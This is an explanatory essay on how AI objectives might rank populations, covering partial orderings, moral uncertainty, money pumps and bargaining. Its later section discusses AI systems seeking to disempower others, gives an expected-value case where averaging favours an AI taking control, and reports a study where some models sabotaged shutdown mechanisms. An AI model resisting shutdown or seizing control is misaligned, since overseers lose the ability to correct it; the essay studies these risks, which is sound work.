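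Adding up life-years also allows some existing people to be sacrificed for others. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 56, so it would pass the simplest test. His models with diminishing returns and priority for the worst-off partly address this problem. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

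Bostrom's paper describes another way the advice can change with the population. If the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait decades. By then, a new generation may be in charge with its own reasons to wait, and the launch may never happen. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more concerned about a single dominant actor with broad control over timing. A powerful AI system that served whoever was alive at the time could be in that position.

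## Objectives that leave some populations unranked

Leaving some comparisons open is one way to avoid the contradiction in Broome's argument about neutral additions. Having no child is then unranked against having a child at wellbeing level 5 or at level 8, but having a child at 8 is still better than having one at 5. Eckersley applies the same idea to the impossibility theorems. His first proposal is to give high-stakes AI systems a partial ordering, a ranking without cycles in which some pairs of outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

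He has in mind people who are torn between aims they can't trade off. Some systems that learn from human feedback let a person decline to say which of two actions is better, but they treat this either as no information or as a sign that the actions are about equally good. Being torn is different from both. Someone who finds populations A and Z equally good should prefer A as soon as its thousand people rise from 100 to 101, whereas someone who is torn may still be torn after the rise. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that if the system insists on an answer, the person may choose one way today and the other way tomorrow, which makes them look irrational to it.

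A partial ordering is incomplete, so no utility function represents it in the strict sense. It is coherent only in the weaker sense of having no cycles.

### Why one open comparison is never enough

The impossibility theorems rely on cycles, such as the one through A, A+ and Z. A partial ordering can break such a cycle by leaving some pairs incomparable, without reversing any of the judgements behind it. Eckersley proves that at least two pairs must be incomparable.

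Suppose populations w₁, w₂, …, wₙ form a cycle. The conditions require each population to be at least as good as the one before it, and w₁ to be at least as good as wₙ. At least one of these comparisons must be strict, meaning "better", since otherwise the populations could all be equally good. Now suppose the ranking leaves open only the comparison between wₙ and w₁. The other comparisons still hold, so by transitivity wₙ is at least as good as w₁. The ranking therefore does compare this pair, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies to any other single comparison, because a cycle has no natural starting point.

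Leaving two comparisons undecided is enough to break one cycle, because cutting a loop in two places leaves two separate chains. Arrhenius once considered leaving more undecided. Eckersley quotes his suggestion that someone might say moral theory gives no answer in cases with cycles, much as quantum mechanics does not let physicists derive an electron's next position and velocity from its current ones.

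Eckersley states his result in terms of conditions, but his proof is about comparisons. In Arrhenius's 2011 cycle, General Non-Extreme Priority helps support two of the links, so the proof allows both gaps (pairs left unranked) to fall on that one condition. The minimum of two gaps applies to each cycle separately, and there are endless cycles with different numbers of people and different welfare levels, so a ranking may have to leave a vast number of pairs open.

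### A range of critical levels

One such ranking can be built from the critical-level view. Designers who can't agree on its constant, *c*, could use every value from 0 to 10. One population is then better than another only if it scores higher at every value in the range. If some values favour one population and some favour the other, the two are incomparable. The difference between two scores changes in a straight line as *c* changes, so designers need to check only *c* = 0 and *c* = 10.

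| Constant | A | A+ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 10 | 90,000 | −8,900,000 | −8,800,000 |

Z is better than A+ because the two populations are the same size and Z scores 100,000 more whatever the value of the constant *c*. A+ scores higher than A when *c* is below about 1.001 and lower when *c* is above that, so A and A+ are incomparable. A and Z are also incomparable, because their order changes when *c* is about 1.101. Two of the three pairs are therefore unranked, the minimum under Eckersley's theorem.

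Eckersley mentions Broome's vague neutral-level theory as a plausible example of an uncertain ranking. Broome's "neutral level" is the critical level, not the zero point on the welfare scale. He holds that it is vague where this level lies, just as it is vague how many grains of sand make a heap. His theory agrees with the critical-range theory when every candidate level gives the same order. When the candidate levels rank A and Z differently, the critical-range theory treats the two as incomparable, so neither is better, whereas on Broome's theory one may be better although there is no definite answer about which. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson draws a similar distinction in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) for a person who can't choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. A system that has to act gets no guidance whether the options are incomparable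 or their ranking is vague.

The designers still have to choose the ends of the range. If it ran from 5 to 10, adding a person at 3 would lower the score at every value in the range, and adding one person in agony could rank above adding a large enough number of people at 3, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again. A large enough population at 10.1 would also still be better than A, as it is with a single constant of 10. Raising the top of the range to 50 would require people in the larger population to have much better lives for it to rank above A. But then creating someone at 40, which most people would call a good life, would no longer count as an improvement.

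Leaving some populations unranked can also keep gains and losses to existing people from determining whether a plan is better or worse. Suppose a plan lowers the welfare of 1,000 existing people by 1 each and adds 1,000 new people at 5. The score rises by 4,000 if *c* is 0 and falls by 6,000 if it is 10, so the plan is incomparable with leaving things alone. Yet it harms everyone who already exists and adds only people whose existence was supposed to make the world neither better nor worse. If the existing people each gained 1 instead, the score would rise by 6,000 or fall by 4,000, so the plan still wouldn't count as an improvement.

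### No verdict instead of a wrong one

When *c* ranges from 0 to 10, the ranking avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions as Arrhenius defines them. Lives at 1.2 lower the score when *c* is 10, so no number of them is better than A. When *c* is 0, people with negative welfare lower the score and people with positive welfare raise it, so adding unhappy people is never better than adding happy ones. The ranking also meets all three conditions of the 2000 theorem and avoids the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, but it can do all this only because it leaves some populations unranked.

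Two of the judgements about the three populations are that A+ is no worse than A and that Z is not better than A. A ranking that leaves both pairs incomparable satisfies these judgements, since neither member of an incomparable pair is better or worse than the other. But most people seem to believe something stronger, that A is at least as good as Z, and this is false if A and Z are incomparable.

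Four of the five conditions in Arrhenius's 2011 theorem require one population to be "at least as good as" another, so an objective that leaves the two incomparable can also fail these conditions. The critical range meets the three conditions that compare populations of equal size but fails Weak Quality Addition and Weak Non-Sadism. In both cases, it fails because it leaves two populations unranked, not because it ranks them in the opposite order.

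Such a failure can be serious. If Z has 1,000 more people at −100, this larger population still scores higher than A when *c* is 0, but when *c* is 10 it scores −8,910,000 and A scores 90,000. So the ranking does not place a thousand excellent lives above a million drab ones together with a thousand lives of torment.

This is still arguably an improvement on the total view, which ranks the population with the torment higher. A system that maximised total welfare would have a reason to bring that population about whenever it could, whereas a system using the partial ordering would not. Designers can also see from the unranked comparison where their own moral judgements conflict, so they could program the system to stop at exactly those choices and refer them to a person.

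However, people who accept Weak Quality Addition are sure that A is better in the case involving torment, so a ranking with a gap there misrepresents their view. The ranking also no longer prohibits the system from picking the worse population. Designers can at least predict what a wrong ranking will lead to. If the populations are unranked, the outcome depends on a further rule for choosing, which designers also have to examine.

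Whether leaving some populations unranked is an improvement therefore depends mostly on what the system does when it encounters them. If it stops and someone else decides carefully, having no ranking is clearly better than having a wrong one. If it picks one anyway, it may produce the same outcome that made people reject the total view.

### What a system could do with an unranked pair

Eckersley calls this the largest difficulty with his proposal. He lists six things a system might do and says "None of these options are ideal", though he thinks some will work in some applications.

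When its objective leaves the options unranked, the system could do nothing. That is a sensible default in many areas of engineering, but here inaction also affects who exists. If a clinic can't decide between two embryos and transfers neither, neither child will be born. It may also be unclear what counts as inaction. If a program already creates new digital minds every hour, doing nothing could mean letting it continue or no longer running it.

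Asking for human supervision avoids this problem if someone is available and has time to think. But the people asked may be just as torn, since the gaps in the ranking came from conflicts in human judgement. With a range from 0 to 10, every proposal to create one person at a level between those values is left unranked. A system that manages digital minds could produce thousands of these proposals a day, and a supervisor who approves them all without reading them is not exercising judgement.

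Choosing at random avoids favouring the same moral aim every time. But a fair coin would give the population with a thousand tormented people the same chance as A of being chosen. Designers could forbid certain outcomes before the toss, but they would then be ranking some of the pairs they had left unranked.

The system could also search harder for an option that is clearly better. Suppose it is stuck between A and Z and finds a way to support 1,000 people at 100 and another 999,000 at 12. This population scores about 12.1 million if *c* is 0 and about 2.1 million if *c* is 10, so it is better than both A and Z. Searching might be the most useful of the six responses for a capable planner, but when resources are fixed there may be no such option, and the delay from searching can itself change who is born.

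The system can treat the options as equally good only as a rule for choosing between them. They can't all be equal in value, because if A were equal to both A+ and Z, then A+ and Z would be equal to each other, but Z is better than A+. The rule also lets the system swap freely between incomparable plans, which leads to the trouble described below.

Finally, Eckersley suggests that very capable systems could do research to break the tie. This might help if the uncertainty comes from missing facts, such as what a life at 1.2 is like. It is less clear what discovery could settle the critical level, since philosophers have disagreed about it for decades while knowing all the relevant numbers. A system that decided on a critical level would again have a complete ranking, with all its implications.

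### Swapping plans and ending up worse off

The classic objection to incomplete rankings is that a system can end up with a worse option through a series of swaps, even if no single swap is for something worse. Suppose a system is planning a settlement where nobody lives yet, so no one gains or loses while the plans change. Its first plan is A, with 1,000 people at 100. It can switch to Z, which isn't worse, and it does. It can then replace Z with a version of A in which everyone is at 99. That version isn't worse than Z, since the two are incomparable, so the system switches again. Its final plan is worse than its first for all 1,000 people.

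Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* traces the structure of this case to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The case is weaker than the usual money pump for cyclic preferences because the system doesn't have to make either swap. A cautious system would keep A from the start, since giving it up could lead to something worse but not to anything better.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) agrees that a rational agent should be cautious in this way, but he constructs a case in which that caution produces the loss. The population version of this case has four stages, and the system knows all of them in advance.

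| Stage | The system can settle for | Or it can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people at 99 | go on to stage 2 |
| 2 | 1,000 people at 98 | go on to stage 3 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 people at 1.2 | go on to stage 4 |
| 4 | 1,000 people at 100 | choose 1,000,000 people at 1.1 |

The system reasons backwards from stage 4, where the two populations are incomparable and it might choose either. Going on from stage 3 could therefore lead to a million people at 1.1, which is worse than a million at 1.2, and could not lead to anything better, because A is not better than Z. So the system would settle at stage 3. This means that its choice at stage 2 is between 1,000 people at 98 and a million at 1.2. These are also incomparable, so it might settle for 98. At stage 1, then, going on risks 98 instead of 99 and cannot lead to anything better than 99. The system settles for 99, although it could have had 1,000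 people at 100 by refusing every offer before stage 4.

Gustafsson concludes from cases like this that rationality requires completeness. In his view, preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in any possible situation, however unlikely, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone ever facing the four stages. He also answers the objection that no limited mind could rank every pair of options. A calculator computes sums as needed without storing them all, and a rational agent likewise needs only a method for ranking options when it compares them.

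Gustafsson assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still available. At stage 4 the system therefore ignores that it has already passed up a million people at 1.2, so it has to guard against this at earlier stages.

### Remembering what the system turned down

Thornley rejects that assumption for artificial agents. He proposes that a system that has turned down an option should never later choose anything worse than it. In the settlement example, a system that gave up A for Z would refuse the version of A at 99 and keep Z. In the four-stage case, a system that went past stage 3 could not choose a million people at 1.1, so it would take A. A system that turned down 99 could not later choose 98. Going past stage 1 would then lead to A or Z. Neither is worse than 1,000 people at 99, and A is better, so caution no longer gives the system a reason to settle early.

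Thornley argues that the policy never requires a system to act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its later choices. Suppose the system has given up option A, and the policy now forbids B because B is worse than A. The only option left is C, which the system likes even less than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. The system would have foreseen that giving up A could lead only to something worse, so it would not have given A up.

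Gustafsson discusses a closely related policy of sticking to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He grants that it would block his argument but doubts that rationality requires it. The only reason not to plan for a million people at 1.1 was that a million at 1.2 was better. By stage 4 the better option is gone, and he regards its loss as a sunk cost. This is a reasonable point about what we can demand of a rational person. But Thornley asks whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, and a designer can build the policy into a system whether or not rationality requires it.

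A simpler policy is to keep the current plan unless a better one is available. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once argued that an agent that won't trade mushroom pizza for anchovy, or anchovy for mushroom, need not lose anything. He later changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* claims that incomplete preferences do lead to a strategy worse than an available alternative.

Sticking with the current plan can go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system starts with A or Z. From A, it can switch to a million people at 1.3, and from Z, it can switch to 1,000 people at 101. Each switch is between incomparable populations, so a system that keeps its current plan refuses both and has an even chance of A or Z. A plan to accept both would give it an even chance of a slightly better version of Z or of A, and the expected score of that plan is higher at every critical level in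 the range.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes the general claim in *Why Not Subagents?*. In Petersen's approach, the system compares whole plans instead of single swaps and avoids any plan that was worse than another when both were available. He proves that a system following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. In the coin example, it would plan to accept both switches.

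The exploitation argument matters in AI research partly because it seems to let us predict what advanced systems will be like. If they will avoid exploitation, and only maximisers of expected utility can avoid it, then they will maximise expected utility. According to a summary by Riley Harris, the philosopher Adam Bales rejects both premises, as well as the further claim that we could predict how a maximiser of expected utility would behave. It seems possible for a system to be exploitable in theory but never meet anyone who exploits it. This is less reassuring for population choices, because an ordinary series of revised plans was enough to make the settlement planners' outcome worse, without any adversary.

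### The price of the rule

A system that remembers what it turned down treats the same options differently depending on its history. Suppose one system has arbitrarily given up A for Z, and another has never had the chance to choose A. Both must now decide between Z and 1,000 people at 99. The second system may choose either, but the first must choose Z, which many people find repugnant, even if A is no longer possible.

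The simplest version of the rule can forbid every remaining option when plans change unexpectedly. Suppose Z also becomes unavailable without warning, leaving only 1,000 people at 99 or 1,000 at 98. Both are worse than A, which the system turned down, so the rule forbids both. Thornley's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the system knows in advance what it will be offered. Designers would need to add an exception.

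A deeper worry is that the rule gradually makes the system act as if it ranked options that its objective leaves unranked. Suppose a system can create 1,000 people at welfare level 2 on Monday and, whatever it did on Monday, another 1,000 people at level 8 on Tuesday. Considered alone, each addition is incomparable with creating nobody. But if the system creates only the first group, it ends up with 1,000 people at level 2 when it could have had 1,000 people at level 8. To avoid that, a system that has created the first group must also create the second.

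Now suppose the system knows it will receive a long series of such offers, each for 1,000 people at a different level. It can avoid an inferior plan only by accepting every offer above some cut-off and refusing every offer below it. An observer could not distinguish it from a system with a single critical level somewhere between 0 and 10.

Petersen does not count this as completing the ranking. Many cut-offs were acceptable to the system before the first offer, and following one doesn't mean preferring it. He compares the system to a mule that can't decide between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer one to the other. He proves that if a system doesn't know what choices lie ahead, some sets of options stay unranked however many choices it faces.

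In the LessWrong discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic replied that the system in effect picks a complete set of preferences at the start and then acts on them. The critic argued that when the question is whether an AI would let people switch it off, its actual behaviour matters more than what it would have found acceptable beforehand. Petersen answered that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference, since the system might choose differently if it faced the same options again.

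That answer is less reassuring when the choice determines who exists. A large decision about population may happen only once, and the people it creates will live with the result. If the cut-off falls near 0, the system will keep adding people whose lives are barely worth living, and if it falls near 10, the system will not create people who would have been glad to live. Designers who left the critical level open because they couldn't agree on it would still get one, set by whichever offers the system happened to accept first. They could let people decide those early cases, but under this rule a handful of decisions would constrain thousands of later ones.

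## Objectives spread over several rival rankings

A partial ordering treats every unranked pair alike, whether its designers are nearly sure which population is better or have no idea. Eckersley's second proposal records how sure they are by giving the system an uncertain ordering, which assigns to each pair of populations a probability that the first is better. A system might be 70% sure that A is better than Z and 30% sure of the reverse. One justification is that some complete ranking is correct but nobody knows which, though the proposal also suits people who think nobody could ever know.

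Eckersley has in mind a model that learns these probabilities from many people's judgements about many real or hypothetical cases. If 70% of the people asked prefer A, the model may put the probability that A is better at 70%. But this figure measures disagreement, and the chance that A really is better could be much higher or lower.

### The smallest possible chance of violating a condition

Eckersley proves that doubt of this kind can't be made arbitrarily small. Suppose an impossibility theorem rests on *n* comparisons that form a cycle. No complete and transitive ranking agrees with all *n*, so every ranking the system considers possible violates at least one. The sum of the *n* probabilities of violation therefore counts each ranking's probability at least once, so it is at least 1. This means at least one comparison has a probability of violation of 1/*n* or more.

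In the three-population example, *n* is 3. Suppose a system's credence in a view, meaning the probability it assigns to that view being correct, is one third for each of the total view, the critical-level view with a constant of 10, and Sider's rank-discounted view.

| View | Order, best first | Judgement violated |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Z, A+, A | Z is not better than A |
| Critical level of 10 | A, Z, A+ | A+ is no worse than A |
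| Rank-discounted (Sider) | A+, A, Z | Z is better than A+ |

Each view violates a different judgement in the cycle, so each judgement has a probability of violation of exactly one third, the lowest that the theorem allows. Any other division of credence among these views makes at least one judgement more likely to be violated. For example, a system that is 95% sure of the total view is at least 95% sure that Z is better than A.

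Designers can use the same reasoning to test a learned model. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to each of three claims: A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z. Every complete ranking violates at least one of these claims, so their chances of violation must add up to at least 100%. Here they add up to only 30%, so no set of probabilities over complete rankings could produce these numbers. Eckersley notes that a system acting on such outputs would have self-contradictory preferences. He also allows that maintaining probabilities over complete rankings at every moment may be impractical. A system might then aim to avoid cycles, keep records of its past choices, and regret some of them as it learns more.

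### Choosing by probability alone

The simplest rule is to choose whichever of two populations is more likely to be better. The total view and Sider's view rank A+ above A, the total view and the critical-level view rank Z above A+, and the critical-level view and Sider's view rank A above Z. The system therefore chooses A+ over A, Z over A+, and A over Z, because in each pair the chosen population has a two-thirds probability of being better. All three views are coherent, yet the system's choices form the cycle that its designers wanted to avoid. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox, and it would also arise if three equal groups of people held the three views and a model learned from their majority judgements.

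A different rule is to choose the option most likely to be the best of all those available. With A, A+ and Z all available, each has a one-third chance of being best. Eckersley suggests that the system should act only if the leading option beats the second by some margin, and otherwise request supervision, as it would in this three-way tie.

This safeguard works only if the system compares all three populations at once. If it must choose between A and A+, A has a one-third probability of being better and A+ has two thirds, so a system with a required margin of 20 percentage points takes A+ without asking. If it is then offered Z, and after that A, it accepts both and completes the cycle. A required margin of 40 points would stop it, but longer cycles need larger margins. In a cycle of 100 populations, with 100 equally probable rankings that each break a different link, every step has a 99%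 probability of being an improvement. Some impossibility proofs, including that of Arrhenius's 2011 theorem, use long chains like this, with many slight steps from excellent lives to drab ones.

The rule's recommendation can also change when a rejected option becomes unavailable. Suppose the credences are 40% in the total view, 35% in the critical-level view and 25% in Sider's view. Z is then the most likely to be best, at 40%. If A+ becomes unavailable, Sider's view ranks A above Z, so A has a 60% chance of being best and the system switches to A.

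Eckersley's other suggestion is to choose at random among the options that are sufficiently likely to be best, in proportion to their probabilities. He accepts that any such system will sometimes violate a condition, but argues that it won't systematically favour one moral aim over the others. He compares this to how wise and cautious people react to hard dilemmas. With equal credences, though, the system would create Z a third of the time. The comparison seems weak for decisions about population size, because cautious people rarely settle large, irreversible questions at random.

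Designers could instead have the system follow the single view in which it has most credence. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, explain why the result depends on how one counts views. Suppose a system has 40% credence in the total view and 20% in each of three critical-level views, with constants of 5, 10 and 15. It follows the total view and prefers Z to A, although it is 60% sure that A is better. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) similarly ranks moral theories by how far the people concerned believe them, and any difference on a higher-ranked theory takes priority over all differences on lower ones. It needs a further procedure when two theories of equal rank disagree.

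### Averaging the scores of rival views

None of these rules depends on how much better one option is than another. The usual remedy is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, by multiplying each view's score for an option by the credence in that view and adding up the results. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, call this the expected moral value approach. It makes a system sensitive to stakes, as people are when they insure a house they don't expect to burn down.

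If every view in the mixture gives numerical scores on a shared scale, averaging the scores by credence again produces one complete ranking. Suppose the system has 50% credence in the total view and 50% in a critical level of 10. A person at welfare *u* then contributes half of *u* plus half of (*u* − 10), which is *u* − 5, so the system behaves as if it were certain of a critical level of 5.

The impossibility theorems apply to that ranking as to any other. Because its critical level is positive, it implies the Sadistic Conclusion, which the total view avoids. After averaging, the system's behaviour no longer reflects the designers' uncertainty and instead follows a critical level that perhaps none of them believes in.

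Averaging across views also gives some of them far more influence than their credence suggests. Greaves and Ord consider adding one person whose life is good but below average. Suppose everyone else has welfare 80, the new person would have 40, and the system has 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view. On the total view, the addition is worth 40 units however many people there are. On the average view, it is a loss of 40 divided by the new population size. Once there are 100 other people, the expected value is positive and the system creates the person, although it is 99% sure that this makes things worse. If a unit on the average view counted a million times as much, the system would create the person only once there were about 99 million others.

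They prove that, for any credence in the total view above zero and any fixed way of comparing units, the total view determines the ranking in their examples once the populations are large enough. This holds against the average view, variable-value views, Sider's view and views that count only present people. When the system also has credence in critical-level views, the critical-level view whose constant is the credence-weighted average dominates instead. That view may favour fewer people if the extra lives would have welfare below the constant.

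Greaves and Ord estimate whether the stakes in real choices are large enough for the total view to decide them even when the system gives it little credence. Suppose humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion new people per century, and that present people could lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if each gave up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. If both views value benefits to present people equally, the total view's reason to make the sacrifice is 99 times as strong as the present-people view's reason to refuse. The system would make the sacrifice if its credence in the total view were more than about 1% of its credence in the present-people view. For settling 100,000 planets, the ratio between the strengths of the two reasons is about 100 million, on cautious assumptions about how many people would live there and how well.

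A system that averages rival rankings by credence, with 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view, prefers Z to A, because 1% of the 1,100,000 extra units of total welfare far exceeds the loss in average welfare. Greaves and Ord accept that a tiny credence in an absurd view, such as one on which burning cats for fun is very good, shouldn't control a person's choices. But they think an honest inquirer should have at least about 1% credence in additive views, so they see the result for extinction and space settlement as more like buying insurance. They find the preference for populations like Z harder to defend, and they don't think it unreasonable to reject averaging altogether.

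### Different units, different choices

These results require a common unit. It is not obvious how many points of average welfare equal one point of total welfare, because neither view includes a way to convert between them. When two views agree about some cases, such as the value of helping someone who already exists, designers can set the units so that both views give those cases the same value. They could also rescale the views to give each equal influence, for example by scoring each view's worst available option 0 and its best 1. Or they could treat each view as having many versions with different stakes, and divide their credence among the versions.

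The table gives the average scores for equal credence in the total view, the critical level of 10 and Sider's view. The last row adds an option Y, with 100 million people at welfare 0.001, which is not the best option on any of the three views.

| Method | A | A+ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores averaged as they stand | 63,667 | −2,599,663 | −2,533,329 |
| Rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
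| Rescaled from 0 to 1 with Y available | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

Without rescaling, Sider's view hardly affects the result, because its scores never exceed 1,010 while the others run into the millions. Rescaling gives it equal weight. But Y scores so badly on the critical-level view that including it shrinks the rescaled gaps between A, A+ and Z on that view, and A+ moves to the top. A system that rescales over the options it is given might therefore change its decision because a terrible option was added. Rescaling over every possible population would avoid this, but scores on the total view have no upper or lower limit, so there is no best or worst population to set the scale.

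Averaging also cannot accommodate the partial orderings that Eckersley proposes elsewhere. If the system has even 5% credence that A and Z are incomparable, there is no number to average for that 5%. Newberry and Ord mention a related problem for this approach, which is that on one interpretation, a small credence in widespread incomparability would make every option incomparable.

### Parliaments and bargains

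Newberry and Ord develop Nick Bostrom's 2006 suggestion of an imaginary parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises before they vote. With 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view, the total view gets one delegate in 100, however high the stakes are on that view. This method does not require comparing the views' units.

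If the largest group always won, it would have no reason to negotiate. Newberry and Ord therefore suppose that the delegates expect a lottery, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to offer concessions. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so an unpopular option can't win by luck. The delegates are imaginary, so one can stipulate that they never learn the actual rule.

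Eckersley doubts that parliaments help, since the theorems cover any complete ranking that a parliament produces. But a parliament need not produce a complete ranking. Newberry and Ord give an example with three options and three views, each held by a third of the delegates. If the parliament votes on the options two at a time, its choices form a cycle with the same structure as the one through A, A+ and Z.

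Deciding everything at once would avoid this and allow better bargains. Suppose a system will decide first whether to create ten people and later whether to create a million. The total view's delegates would concede the first decision to win the second, and the other delegates might accept. If the parliament considers each decision alone, it can't make this trade, and the result may be worse according to every view. But Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a single debate about all the system's future choices would be impossibly complicated.

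Bargaining theory offers a more exact procedure. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the views as negotiators and adapt a solution by the mathematician John Nash. The system picks the option, or lottery over options, that maximises

(gain on view 1)^p₁ × (gain on view 2)^p₂ × …,

where each *p* is the credence in that view and each gain is the improvement over a "disagreement point", the outcome if the negotiators fail to agree. Multiplying all of one view's scores by 1,000 multiplies every product by the same factor, so it doesn't change the choice. Splitting a view into several identical copies makes no difference either.

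The solution depends heavily on the disagreement point, which the views themselves don't determine. Suppose failure to agree gives each view the score of its worst option. A is worst on the total view, A+ on the critical-level view, and Z on Sider's view, so choosing any one of them for certain makes the product zero. With equal credences, the solution is an almost even lottery between A and A+. If failure to agree would instead leave the world empty, with a score of zero on every view, the solution is A for certain. The critical-level view gives A+ and Z negative scores, so its negotiator has little reason to accept a risk of either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging.

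Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend a newer version in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, partly with an example about births. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, which opposes creating people. She can pay for a fertility programme that leads to two more births, a contraception programme that leads to two fewer, or bed nets that protect children from malaria. Without a deal, each view's representative would spend its share of her money on its own programme whatever the other did, and the effects would cancel out. If the representatives can make a deal, they fund the bed nets, which both prefer to that outcome.

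The example is a best case for bargaining because a third option is acceptable on both views. In the choice between A, A+ and Z, the bargainers can only divide the probability among the options, and the result will be a bad mistake according to one of the views.

### Moral certainty and power over others

Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives goes beyond population ethics. A system with almost any specific goal may find that people, companies or other AI systems could interfere with it, which gives it a reason to take away their power to interfere. He suspects that this danger is closely connected to moral certainty, and notes that totalitarian political movements have often claimed to be certain of what is right.

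Eckersley proposes two conjectures. Under the "totalitarian convergence conjecture", powerful agents with certain and open-ended objectives will seek to disable or disempower others in all or almost all cases. The conjecture makes an exception for objectives that designers have tuned very finely to preserve all other agents, but he is unsure whether such tuning is possible. Under the "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture", powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not seek to disable or disempower others unless those others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives. He gives reasons for both conjectures but does not prove them.

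Read literally, the two conjectures conflict when an uncertain system averages scores. A system with equal credence in critical levels of 0 and 10 acts like one that is certain of 5, as long as neither can learn more about which level is correct. The first conjecture implies that the certain system will almost always try to disempower others, and the second implies that the uncertain one usually won't, yet both systems make the same choices. Any protection must therefore come from the system's decision rule or from its ability to learn from people.

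In assistance games, only the human knows the preferences that the machine is supposed to serve, so deferring to the human is valuable because the machine can learn from their judgment. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if people want it and −10 if they don't, and the machine assigns a 60% probability that they do. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the machine defers to a person who always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only when people want it, so deferring has an expected value of 6.

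Deferring is worth less if the person sometimes errs. In this example, deferring beats acting at once only if the person's error rate is lower than the machine's chance of being wrong. A machine that is 60% sure defers to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, while one that is 95% sure defers only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. A fully certain machine never gains by deferring.

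Benavoli and colleagues prove similar results for machines that learn from people's stated preferences. The machine always stays under human supervision if the person is fully rational, but if the person's rationality is limited, it does so only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about what the person wants. This supports part of the second conjecture. But modelling that uncertainty is necessary, not sufficient, and the machine has less reason to defer as it learns. It also has more reason to overrule people who seem irrational only because they had to choose between incomparable options.

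These results also depend on what the system is uncertain about. In an assistance game, human preferences are the standard of success, so people have information that the system lacks. An uncertain ordering of populations may instead represent doubt about which ranking is morally correct. If philosophers and the public know no more about the right critical level than the system does, it learns little by asking them. Its designers would need another reason for it to defer, such as people's right to decide.

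A more general objection to the second conjecture is that resources are useful under most moral views. The total view favours using extra energy and computing power to create more good lives, the critical-level view favours using them to create more lives above the constant, and Sider's view favours using them to give a few people superb lives. A system uncertain which of the three is right could still be sure that the resources were worth acquiring, and could decide later how to use them. Uncertainty might even make control more attractive, because control keeps the system's options open. Eckersley's exception for agents who threaten a wide range of objectives would then apply to anyone who competes for the same resources or can switch the system off.

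The objection is weaker if the system has credence in views that condemn taking control, but averaging across views can still favour it. For example, a system might be 99% sure that disempowering humanity would be as bad as losing eight billion good lives, and give 1% credence to a view on which it would allow a gain of a trillion. The expected gain is ten billion lives, which exceeds the expected loss of about 7.9 billion. A system that acts only on what is probably best would refuse to take control, so it would be safer in this case, but the same rule can make its choices between populations cyclic.

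Researchers have begun to test related behaviour in language models. Benavoli and colleagues describe a study in which Schlatter and co-authors gave a model several tasks and warned it that it would be shut down when it began the next one. Some 2025 models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it came from the user, even though the system prompt is supposed to take priority.

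This is evidence that a system can resist control while pursuing an ordinary task, but the comparison was between places to put an instruction, not between certain and uncertain objectives. A test of Eckersley's conjectures would have to vary the system's moral uncertainty while keeping its task, abilities and decision rule the same. For the shutdown problem itself, Benavoli and colleagues would combine uncertainty with a rule that gives an instruction to shut down absolute priority over the system's other aims, so that no gain on its task could justify disobeying.

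## Leaving the ranking to human judgement

Designers who can't settle on a ranking of populations, or on probabilities for several rankings, could choose not to write one. They could train the system on people's judgements about populations and use whatever objective it learns. Or they could keep decisions that affect who will exist away from the system by forbidding some actions and referring the rest to people.

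### A learned score is still a ranking

A common way to align language models with human values is to show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The same method could score populations. But giving every outcome a single score ranks them all, and the impossibility theorems apply to learned rankings too, as Eckersley argues.

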